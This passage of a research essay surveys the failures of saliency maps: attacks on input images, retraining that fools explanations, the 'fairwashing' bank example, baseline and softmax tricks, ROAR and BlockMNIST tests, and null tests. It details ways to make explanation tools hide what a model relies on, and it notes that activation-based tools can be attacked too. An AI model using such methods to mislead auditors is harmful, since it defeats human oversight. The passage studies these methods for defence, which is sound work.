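$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast each slope changes as each input moves. If the step is perpendicular to the gradient, the term $\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$ is zero, so the output changes only by the last term. If the step also has length $s$ and lies along an eigenvector of $H$ with curvature $\lambda$, the output changes by $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$ and the gradient by $\lambda s$. For small $s$, $s^2$ is much smaller than $s$, so a large $\lambda$ can change the gradient's direction a lot while the output barely changes.

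The function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+500x_2^2$ has gradient $(1,\,1000x_2)$ and curvature 1000 along $x_2$. Moving from $(1,0)$ to $(1,0.01)$ raises the output from 1 to 1.05, since $\tfrac12\cdot1000\cdot0.01^2=0.05$. The same step changes the gradient from $(1,0)$ to $(1,10)$, since $1000\cdot0.01=10$. A plain gradient map gives all the importance to $x_1$ before the step, and ten times as much to $x_2$ as to $x_1$ after it.

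An image leaves an attacker plenty of room for such steps. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, and so 150,527 independent directions perpendicular to the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues also showed that small changes add up across inputs. For a single unit $f=g(w\cdot x)$, nudging every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes each score, relative to its old value, by

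$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)},$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If $w$ has length 1 and $d$ equally large entries, that sum is $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels) and 388 for the larger picture. Ghorbani and colleagues did find CIFAR-10 maps harder to attack than ImageNet maps, although they also used a different network for each.

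The single unit doesn't fully explain the attacks. All its scores grow by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same, and the step that changes them most also changes the prediction most. With several units that have different weights, the step that changes the scores most is no longer the one that changes the prediction most.

ReLU networks need one more step in the argument. They are piecewise linear, so $H$ is zero almost everywhere, and all the bending happens at kinks, where a ReLU switches on or off and the gradient jumps. Both groups therefore searched for their perturbations on a copy of the network with a smooth substitute for the ReLU, the softplus,

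$$\operatorname{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big),$$

and then tested the resulting images on the original network. As $\beta$ grows, the softplus approaches the ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that in a softplus network, under mild conditions, the normalized gradient at two nearby inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with the same output can differ by at most $\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0)$. The constant $C$ depends on the weights, and $d$ is the distance between the inputs along the surface on which the output is constant. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two images that look alike may still have very different maps.

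### What smoothing fixes

The bound suggests a defense that Dombrowski and colleagues called β-smoothing. They kept the ReLU network for predictions but computed the map on a copy that used softplus instead, with $\beta$ around 1. For manipulated images, lowering $\beta$ restored the original maps. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but such attacks worked considerably less well. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but took more computation, because it needs a pass through the network for each noisy copy of the input. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a one-layer network, β-smoothing and SmoothGrad agree if the noise has a suitable distribution.

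There is a simple way to see what SmoothGrad does with plain gradients. With unlimited noisy copies,

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb E\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big],$$

so the averaged map is the exact gradient map of a blurred version of the network. Wang and colleagues report a different verdict by Seo and colleagues, who concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. On the identity above, how much it helps should depend on the kind of curvature. Blurring rounds off kinks and removes fast wiggles, but it leaves broad curvature alone. If we average $x_1+500x_2^2$ over noise, we only add a constant, and the gradient still turns from $(1,0)$ to $(1,10)$.

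Smoothing the explanation also has a drawback, because the map then describes the smoothed function instead of the deployed model. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that as $\beta$ falls, gradient maps look more like those from guided backpropagation and LRP. Guided backpropagation did worst in the original randomization test, so the smoothed maps may be more stable partly because they depend less on the model.

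The alternative is to smooth the network itself, so that the map and the prediction come from the same function. Ghorbani and colleagues proposed doing this by penalizing large weight matrices during training, which limits how fast the gradient can change, but they did not test the proposal.

They also defended the maps, arguing that a gradient map is supposed to measure the network's sensitivity at one point and does so correctly both before and after the attack. In the worked example, the slope along $x_2$ at $(1,0.01)$ really is 10. On this view, the fragility that the attacks exposed is in the network, not the method.

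This defense seems right about slopes, but a reader usually wants to know which inputs mattered. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by only 0.05, so a map of $(1,10)$ ranks them in the wrong order. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives $(1,\,0.05)$. For any sum of one-variable functions, it assigns each input its own part of the change in output, so an attack on it can work only if inputs interact. Pixels in a deep network do interact, but this extra requirement may partly explain why integrated gradients was harder to manipulate.

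*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and concludes from the same attacks that saliency maps are not identifiable. It argues that if a map were determined by the answers to the questions it is meant to settle, a perturbation that preserved those answers would also preserve the map. But the attacks preserve only the output. They don't show that the network would still react the same way to removing a given pixel, and a network with many kinks might not. Telling a faulty map from a fragile network requires a separate check of what the network relies on.

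### Small changes to the weights

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained three ImageNet networks without changing the images. They added a penalty on the saliency maps to the usual classification loss. One version of the penalty trained every map to highlight the image's border, wherever the object was. They then counted how many of 10,000 validation images had maps close enough to the target, using a threshold they chose.

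| Network | GradCAM maps moved to the frame | Top-1 accuracy before | Top-1 accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| ResNet50 | 97.3% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 74.4% | 73.7% |

An attack on the input has to be repeated for each image, but retraining the model once changed the maps even for images the attacker had never seen. Heo and colleagues also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in composite pictures that contained both. With LRP, this worked on about 95 percent of the pictures for VGG19 and on none for DenseNet121. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, since producing visibly false maps lowered VGG19's top-5 accuracy by around 10 percent, compared with about 1 percent for the other manipulations.

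The retraining might have changed which parts of the image the networks relied on, in which case the new maps would be correct. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet121 that they had retrained to keep GradCAM from highlighting the pixels it originally scored highest. When they disturbed parts of each image in the order given by the original network's map, the predictions of the original and retrained networks degraded almost identically. Following the retrained network's own map degraded the prediction less than picking pixels at random. The retrained network apparently still relied on the same parts of the image, while its map highlighted other parts. This is better evidence of a faulty explanation than the input attacks are, though it comes from one network and one kind of manipulation.

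Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explained why retraining can do this, beginning with an invented bank. The bank scores loan applicants by $0.9\times\text{gender}+0.1\times\text{income}$, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and income scaled to a similar size. The gradient is $(0.9,\,0.1)$, which gives the discrimination away. The bank now adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes}$ is therefore zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing a single decision. The new gradient is

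$$(0.9,\;0.1,\;0)+1000\,(0,\;0.4,\;-1)=(0.9,\;400.1,\;-1000).$$

Gender now looks negligible next to the two financial inputs. If we multiply by the inputs, income scores 400.1 times income and taxes score −400 times income. These scores nearly cancel, but a reader who looks only at the largest bars won't notice.

The new gradient is still correct, but it describes an applicant whose income rises while their taxes stay the same, and no such applicant exists. Training data constrain a network's outputs only on inputs like the data, so the slopes in all other directions can take any value. Anders and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the data vary in only $d$ directions within a space of $D$ dimensions, then for any target map there is a classifier that has the same outputs as the original on all the data, and whose gradient map differs from the (suitably scaled) target by a mean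 squared error of at most $d/D$. For images, $d$ is probably far smaller than $D$.

They also did this with networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, retraining them until the maps showed the number 42. The SSIM between the maps and the target was around 0.8, the mean squared change in the outputs was around 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. One retrained network was enough to manipulate the maps from the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at the same time.

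Their remedy is to delete the part of the map that points away from the data. For the bank, they remove the direction $(0,\,0.4,\,-1)$, along which no applicant varies. Both the original and the doctored classifier then get the map $(0.9,\,0.086,\,0.034)$, in which gender again has the largest value. For images, they must estimate the directions in which the data vary, using an image's nearest neighbors or an autoencoder. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10, and Anders and colleagues expected it to require heavy computation and be difficult for ImageNet. An attacker can also target the corrected maps, but with much less success. Concept scores and sparse autoencoder latents also depend on the input and the weights, so an attacker can try to manipulate them by changing either one.

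### The same predictions from different arithmetic

The retrained networks kept their outputs only approximately, or only on the data. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks that match exactly. They added a constant vector $m$ to every input and changed the bias $b$ of each first-layer unit to $b-w\cdot m$. The unit then computes

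$$w\cdot(x+m)+b-w\cdot m=w\cdot x+b,$$

so everything after it is the same as before. One network read MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other read them with values from −1 to 0. Both had an accuracy of 98.3 percent.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input gave different ones. It scores every pixel with value 0 as zero, which means the background in the first encoding, where black is 0, and the brightest parts of the stroke in the second, where white is 0. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline also gave different maps, because that baseline is a black picture in the first encoding and a white picture in the second. When Kindermans and colleagues used a black picture as the baseline in both, the maps matched.

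A black baseline doesn't protect against every shift. Kindermans and colleagues chose $m$ so that the gradient times input map for one particular digit would show a cat. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible, and the cat still appeared with gradient times input and with integrated gradients from either baseline. SmoothGrad doesn't help, because it averages maps that all contain the same error.

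In these examples, the map changes because of the baseline, not because the model is fragile, since the two networks treat corresponding images identically. If we shift the baseline by the same $m$ as the input, $x-x'$ stays the same and so does the integrated gradients map. A user can therefore avoid the problem by defining the baseline as a particular picture rather than as the number zero, provided they know how the data was encoded.

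A related trick works at the other end of the network. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add one arbitrary function $g(x)$ to every logit. The softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function $g$ to every logit $f_i$ leaves every probability unchanged for every input, but it changes the gradient of each logit from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i+\nabla g$, which can be anything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a VGG19 network. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner for every class, while heatmaps computed from probabilities did not change.

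This is the clearest case of a faulty explanation. The map describes the logit correctly, but a single logit affects the prediction only through its difference from the others. The score $S$ for the film sentence avoids this problem because it is a difference between two logits, so $g$ cancels.

Why, then, do logit gradients in ordinary networks look sensible? Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also acts as a rough model of what images of its class look like. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a penalty that improved or worsened this implicit model. Maps from the network with the better implicit model were better at picking out pixels that could be removed harmlessly. They even explained the ordinary network better than its own maps did. A logit map may therefore reflect typical images of a class more than how the network separates that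 class from others.

The gradient of the probability escapes the logit trick:

$$\nabla p_i=p_i\Big(\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j\Big).$$

Adding $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient $\nabla f_j$ leaves the probability gradients unchanged, because the probabilities sum to 1. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that separate training runs could also produce two networks with the same outputs and probability gradients near an input but very different logit gradients.

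Besides depending on other classes' scores, as Simonyan and colleagues noted, probabilities have tiny gradients when the prediction is confident. With two classes, the formula reduces to $p_1(1-p_1)(\nabla f_1-\nabla f_2)$, and at $p_1=0.99$ the factor in front is about 0.01, so small irregularities left over from training can obscure the signal. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods and methods like integrated gradients localized better with logits, while methods in GradCAM's family did better with probabilities. A difference between two logits, such as $S$, avoids both the added function and the shrinking factor, but it requires choosing a class to compare with.

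The softmax also doesn't stop curvature from changing the gradient while the prediction stays nearly the same. Srinivas and Fleuret add a wave $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and its slope by up to 10. SmoothGrad would remove this particular wave, because averaging over noise much wider than one ripple cancels it out.

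## Do saliency maps pick out the inputs that a prediction depends on?

A saliency map can depend on the learned weights and stay stable under small perturbations, yet still mark the wrong pixels. Such a map is input-insensitive, meaning that it doesn't identify the parts of the input that the output depends on. This failure is hard to test for because we don't already know which pixels the network relies on, so we have no correct map to compare with.

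The obvious test is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the prediction gets worse. But as Wang and colleagues point out, deletion can itself make the prediction worse, even if the deleted pixels were unimportant. A photograph full of gray holes is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers have gotten around this either by retraining the network on damaged pictures, so that such pictures are no longer unfamiliar, or by building images for which the right answer is known in advance.

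### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested saliency maps with a method they named ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the top-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of each image's pixels with the average color. Then they trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images, five times, and measured its accuracy on altered test images. Accuracy should fall further when the map is better. For comparison, they also removed pixels chosen at random or by an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

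When a random 90 percent of the pixels were removed, the original network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from testing the original network on images unlike those it had trained on, not from lost information. Retraining also mattered on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carried information about the label. Without it, even the worst possible ranking of the inputs seemed to work, because removing useless inputs quickly lowered accuracy, whereas with retraining accuracy held until informative inputs were removed.

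These are the test accuracies, in percent, after removing 90 percent of the pixels. Birdsnap contains photographs of bird species, and Food 101 contains photographs of dishes.

| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| At random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
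| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |

All three basic methods did worse than random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. On Birdsnap, removing the 90 percent of pixels it ranked highest left accuracy at 65.02 percent, almost where it started. Two variants beat all the other methods by a wide margin. One squares each noisy map before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the noisy maps.

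The maps did worse than random partly because ROAR ranked pixels by signed score, so a pixel with a large negative score counted as the least important. Squaring the scores makes the ranking depend on size alone, and a single squared map did slightly better than random. The usual gradient picture shows absolute values, which also ignore sign, so "barely better than random" is a fairer description of it than "worse than random".

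The rest of the gain comes from squaring before averaging. If a pixel's slope is 3 in one noisy copy and −3 in the next, the plain average is 0 but the average square is 9. SmoothGrad can lose a sensitive pixel this way. Hooker and colleagues did not explain the size of the improvement, but they noticed that the squared maps tended to remove whole objects, while the other maps removed pixels scattered across the image.

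They also ran the test in reverse, keeping the top 10 percent of pixels and removing the rest. On ImageNet, a network retrained on the pixels that squared SmoothGrad ranked highest reached 63.25 percent accuracy, against 63.60 percent for a random 10 percent. The same map was excellent at finding pixels whose removal lowers accuracy, but no better than chance at finding pixels that are enough on their own. "Important" can mean either, and a reader can't tell from the map alone which one it measures.

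### What retraining can hide

ROAR tests a newly trained network rather than the one that produced the maps. Suppose a classifier recognizes horses by a photographer's watermark, and a saliency map correctly marks the watermark. When the watermark is removed, the retrained network can learn to use the horse instead, so accuracy barely falls and the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues knew that redundant inputs could cause this. They removed pixels at several levels partly to detect it, expecting accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy of the information was gone. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), they saw no such case in practice.

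The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a retrained network can learn to recognize the class from that shape. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the information in the pixel values from the information in the mask, and hides the outline of the holes by filling them with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. Because this leak can only keep accuracy up, it can make a good map look bad but can't explain why squared SmoothGrad did so well.

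ROAR may also reward maps for being smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't drop until 70 percent of the pixels were removed. GradCAM scored much better, as did several methods that search for an informative mask. The paper's own method scored slightly below GradCAM, but blurring its maps closed the gap. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, so the improvement must reflect something else.

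Still, the broad ranking has held up. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that GradCAM was far ahead on CIFAR-10 and that integrated gradients did poorly, despite the axioms it satisfies. The amount of retraining the test requires limits such comparisons. Hooker and colleagues needed 540 altered datasets, and the pruning paper left out ImageNet because it would have taken too many retraining sessions.

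### Images with a known answer

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, asked whether pixels with large gradients at least matter more than pixels with small ones. They ranked pixels by the gradient's absolute value, which avoids the problem with signs, and compared two retrained networks. One saw only the top-ranked fraction $k$ of each image and the other only the bottom-ranked fraction:

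$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top }k)-\mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k).$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. For simple networks, the gradient scored above zero on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and about zero on Fashion MNIST. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it scored below zero whenever $k$ was under about 40 percent, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients carried more information about the class than the pixels with the largest.

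This test shares ROAR's weakness, since the retrained networks may use different evidence from the original. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which it is known which part of each image is informative. Each image stacks two blocks in random order: a handwritten 0 or 1 that determines the class, and a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. The trained networks reached 99.99 percent accuracy. Blacking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks relied on the digit, but their gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

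When the digit was always on top, the maps highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues concluded that the gradient marks places where the digit appears in *other* images, an effect they named feature leakage. A small example shows how this can happen. Let an image have ten numbers, with a single 1 or −1 somewhere among the first five to give the class, and zeros everywhere else. The function

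$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

classifies every image correctly. Its gradient is 1 at all five places where the signal could be, although four of them are empty in any given image. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer: a classifier that separates the classes as widely as possible can have equally large gradients in every block where the signal might occur, and zero gradients in the blocks where it never does.

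Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix the problem in the small example, where the empty places hold zeros, but not in BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block contains lines. Integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad all highlighted that block. So did occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records how the output changes.

One can defend the gradient here much as Ghorbani and colleagues defended it against perturbations. Drawing a digit in the other block would probably change the output, so the slope there is real. Shah and colleagues accept that the effect looks natural in hindsight, but object that a reader of the map will wrongly conclude that the lines mattered to this prediction.

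Changing how the network was trained worked better than changing the saliency method. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images perturbed to fool it, produced gradients that highlighted the digit and suppressed the lines. DiffROAR also became positive on all four sets of real images and rose with the size of the training perturbations. This helps a developer who can choose how to train a network, but not someone who has to explain an existing one. The more robust networks were also less accurate on ordinary images.

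### A hospital tag that nobody mentioned

People often use saliency maps to catch a network relying on something it shouldn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a spurious signal in the training data, one that predicts the label there but has no real connection to it. For instance, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class. They also used stripes and a blurred background as signals, and included two other tasks, grading knee arthritis and naming dog breeds.

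Adebayo and colleagues then checked whether each network had learned to rely on the signal. A network counted as spurious if adding the signal to images from other classes switched the prediction to the tagged class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10 percent of the time. For a spurious network and a tagged image, the correct map marks only the tag, and they used SSIM to measure how closely the actual maps resembled it.

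When the tag was visible, the maps did fairly well, with similarity to the correct map ranging from 0.47 to 0.88 across the three tasks and four gradient-based methods. For the blurred background, similarity was only 0.13 to 0.35. The maps also gave false positives. On dog photographs with a tag, the gradient map resembled the tag-only map slightly more for a network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for one that relied on it (0.71). A bright tag on such a map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

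A saliency map can't point to the tag if the tag isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) contrasts such maps with data attribution, which looks for the training examples that influenced a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues tested a data attribution method and found that it also needs a test image with the tag in it. On untagged images, a network that has learned the tag may still produce somewhat different maps from one that hasn't, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective even when nobody knows the signal. But a difference between two networks' maps is less useful to someone who has only one network and doesn't know what to look for.

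The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the most influential training images, and some saw only predictions. A fourth group saw scores from TCAV, which trains a probe for a concept the user names and measures how strongly a class score responds to the probe's direction. The researchers told half the participants to watch for spurious signals. These are the median ratings for the classifier that relied on a spurious signal.

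| What participants saw | Not told of a signal | Told of a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations did make people more doubtful than predictions alone. But a 3 is neutral, and only people who both saw TCAV scores and knew about the possible signals rejected the classifier. TCAV also gave fewer false alarms than the maps in the measurements that didn't involve people. But a user has to think of the tag before TCAV can test for it. The scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, didn't reveal that the network relied on a tag, and TCAV had trouble detecting the blur even when the researchers tested for it.

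### A score that fits opposite behaviors

These experiments leave open whether a better-designed method could succeed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that one large family of methods can't be relied on to answer one kind of question. These methods are complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

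The questions concern local behavior: if one input moves a little, does the output rise, fall or stay the same? A lender's model with a single input, the applicant's income, is enough to show the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the applicant's income be 1, in suitable units, and compare three models:

$$f_A(x)=x,\qquad f_B(x)=\min(2x,\,1),\qquad f_C(x)=\min(3x,\,2-x).$$

All three give 0 at the baseline and 1 for this applicant, so a complete method must give income a score of 1 in each. Yet a small raise would increase the output of $f_A$, leave $f_B$ unchanged and lower the output of $f_C$. The applicant can't learn which of these will happen from the score, but can from the gradient, which is 1, 0 and −1 respectively. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, because any of the three functions can be a term in a larger sum and keep its score.

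The theorem has two main conditions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the range in which the input moves, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Networks with ReLUs easily meet the second condition. Then, for any rule that answers the question from the scores alone,

$$\text{sensitivity}\le 1-\text{specificity}.$$

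Here sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects a behavior that is present, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports that the behavior is absent. Each is the rule's worst rate across models. A coin flip achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

Methods that can fail in the worst case might still work on the networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the methods could be used to predict if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance almost everywhere. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every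 method performed close to chance. The image result seems less damaging than it sounds, since the tests concerned single pixels and people usually read maps by region.

The theorem also doesn't rule out using complete methods to compare an input with a baseline. In the lending example, a score of 1 correctly measures how much income contributes relative to the baseline, but it shouldn't be read as advice about a raise. In the film sentence, the invented score of 2.1 for "incredible" comes from a comparison with a blank input, so it may not show what a slightly weaker adjective would do.

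Replacing a word and running the model again is a good way to test whether a prediction depends on that word, but a poor way to search for the words that matter. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach and calculate how many runs it needs. In one example, the question is whether changing ten pixels of a watermark by 5 percent changes the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 runs detect over 90 percent of the networks that respond, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and in the worst case the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

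### Newer limits and newer tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 has done more to clarify the limits of saliency maps and improve the tests for them than to produce a method that passes those tests. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable, and complete in the sense of ordering every pair. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, as neighboring pixels do, two equally accurate models may each rely on a different one, and a ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of the models.

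*XAI-Units* (2025) provides small hand-built models whose formulas determine the correct scores. The formulas show exactly what each model computes, but they don't settle what a score should mean. *XAI-Units* defines correct scores relative to a baseline, which integrated gradients uses and the plain gradient does not.

*Feature salience* (2026) argues that saliency methods respond to whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative, so planted answers such as artificial lesions in medical images may inflate a method's score. The results for the hospital tag and the blurred background fit this account well. The maps found the conspicuous tag, often marking it even when the network ignored it, and largely missed the inconspicuous blur. The paper calls for re-examining earlier successes, including those on brain scans and tissue images, where the lesion or cancerous cell is often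 also the most conspicuous thing in the picture.

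## Which of these failures should we expect in methods that work on activations?

Some saliency maps did not depend on the model, many could be manipulated, and many were insensitive to the input. If probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders share the causes of those failures, they should fail in similar ways. We should then find probes and latents that are just as readable in untrained networks as in trained ones, explanations that change while the output stays the same, and concepts that a probe can read but the model doesn't use.

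Such predictions are only useful if results could contradict them. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) attributed the problems with saliency maps partly to missing nulls, which are comparison cases that lack the thing a researcher claims to have found. Without a null, researchers can count a plausible picture as a success even though no result would have counted as a failure.

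### A dead salmon in a scanner

In the best-known null test in brain research, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*) scanned a dead salmon with fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations, asked it what each person was feeling, and tested every voxel for a difference in signal between photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the common threshold of p < 0.001, and some of these formed a cluster in the brain cavity.

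At that threshold, noise alone produces about one false positive per 1,000 voxels, so we should expect about eight here. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. Every major software package offered such corrections, but many people skipped them. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant articles in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one, but only 9 of 42 posters at a conference had. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize and, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, may have changed how researchers publish scanning data.

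An untrained network is a similar null for interpretability, because it has learned nothing for an explanation to find. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. They run the method on the trained network and on $B$ randomized ones, and score each explanation with a number $T$, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

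If 3 of 100 randomized networks match the trained one, $\hat p=4/101\approx0.04$. With 20 randomized networks, the p-value can't fall below $1/21\approx0.048$, however good the trained network's explanation is. Instead of randomizing all the weights, researchers can randomize a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, use a checkpoint from partway through training, or shuffle the labels. These nulls test different things, so researchers have to specify which one they are using when they make a prediction.

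The comparison with the salmon is imperfect. Noise pushed the salmon's voxels over the threshold, and a correction for chance removed them. No such correction would help with guided backpropagation, because it approximately redraws the input photograph every time, even when the network's weights are random.

### Four kinds of error

Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified model that should answer questions about the network, such as what the output would be if we set a certain activation to zero. They define the risk of an explanation $e$ as its average error over those questions:

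$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak C),\,S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathfrak C$ is the network together with the inputs of interest, $q(\mathfrak C)$ is the true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, $D$ measures the error, and $\mu$ determines how often each question comes up. These terms let us distinguish four kinds of error: estimation error, misspecification, non-identifiability, and a mismatch between what a method measures and what its user claims.

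Estimation error occurs when limited data leads a method to pick a worse explanation than the best one available, so more data would help. The salmon result is an example, but few saliency failures are of this kind, because backpropagation computes the gradient exactly. One exception is SmoothGrad when it averages over too few noisy copies of the input.

Misspecification means that the permitted kind of explanation is too simple, so even the best one still has some risk. A gradient map gives each input a single slope, which is why the map of $x_1+500x_2^2$ could change direction sharply after a tiny step.

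An explanation is non-identifiable if a different one has the same, lowest possible risk, so we can't choose between them from the evidence. The clearest example from saliency maps is the bank that hid its use of gender, because its decisions on real applicants are consistent with two very different gradients. The arbitrary function added to every logit and the choice of baseline for integrated gradients are also examples.

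A mismatch occurs when a method measures one thing correctly and its user claims another. Integrated gradients correctly compares a loan applicant with a baseline, but its score doesn't show what effect a raise would have. In BlockMNIST, the gradient marks places where a digit could have made a difference, and a reader takes them for places where one did. Guided backpropagation redraws a bird even when the network's weights are random. This is also best described as a mismatch, because the viewer takes the bird for something the network learned. The same goes for pictures of integrated gradients that hide the signs by showing absolute values.

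Some of these assignments are debatable. For the attacks that perturb an image, misspecification seems a better label than non-identifiability, which is how Méloux and colleagues classify them. A given network has only one gradient at a given image, but that gradient summarizes very little of the network's behavior.

### Two units that do the same job

An example in the paper's appendix shows what an identifiable explanation requires. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. We want to know which units produce the output.

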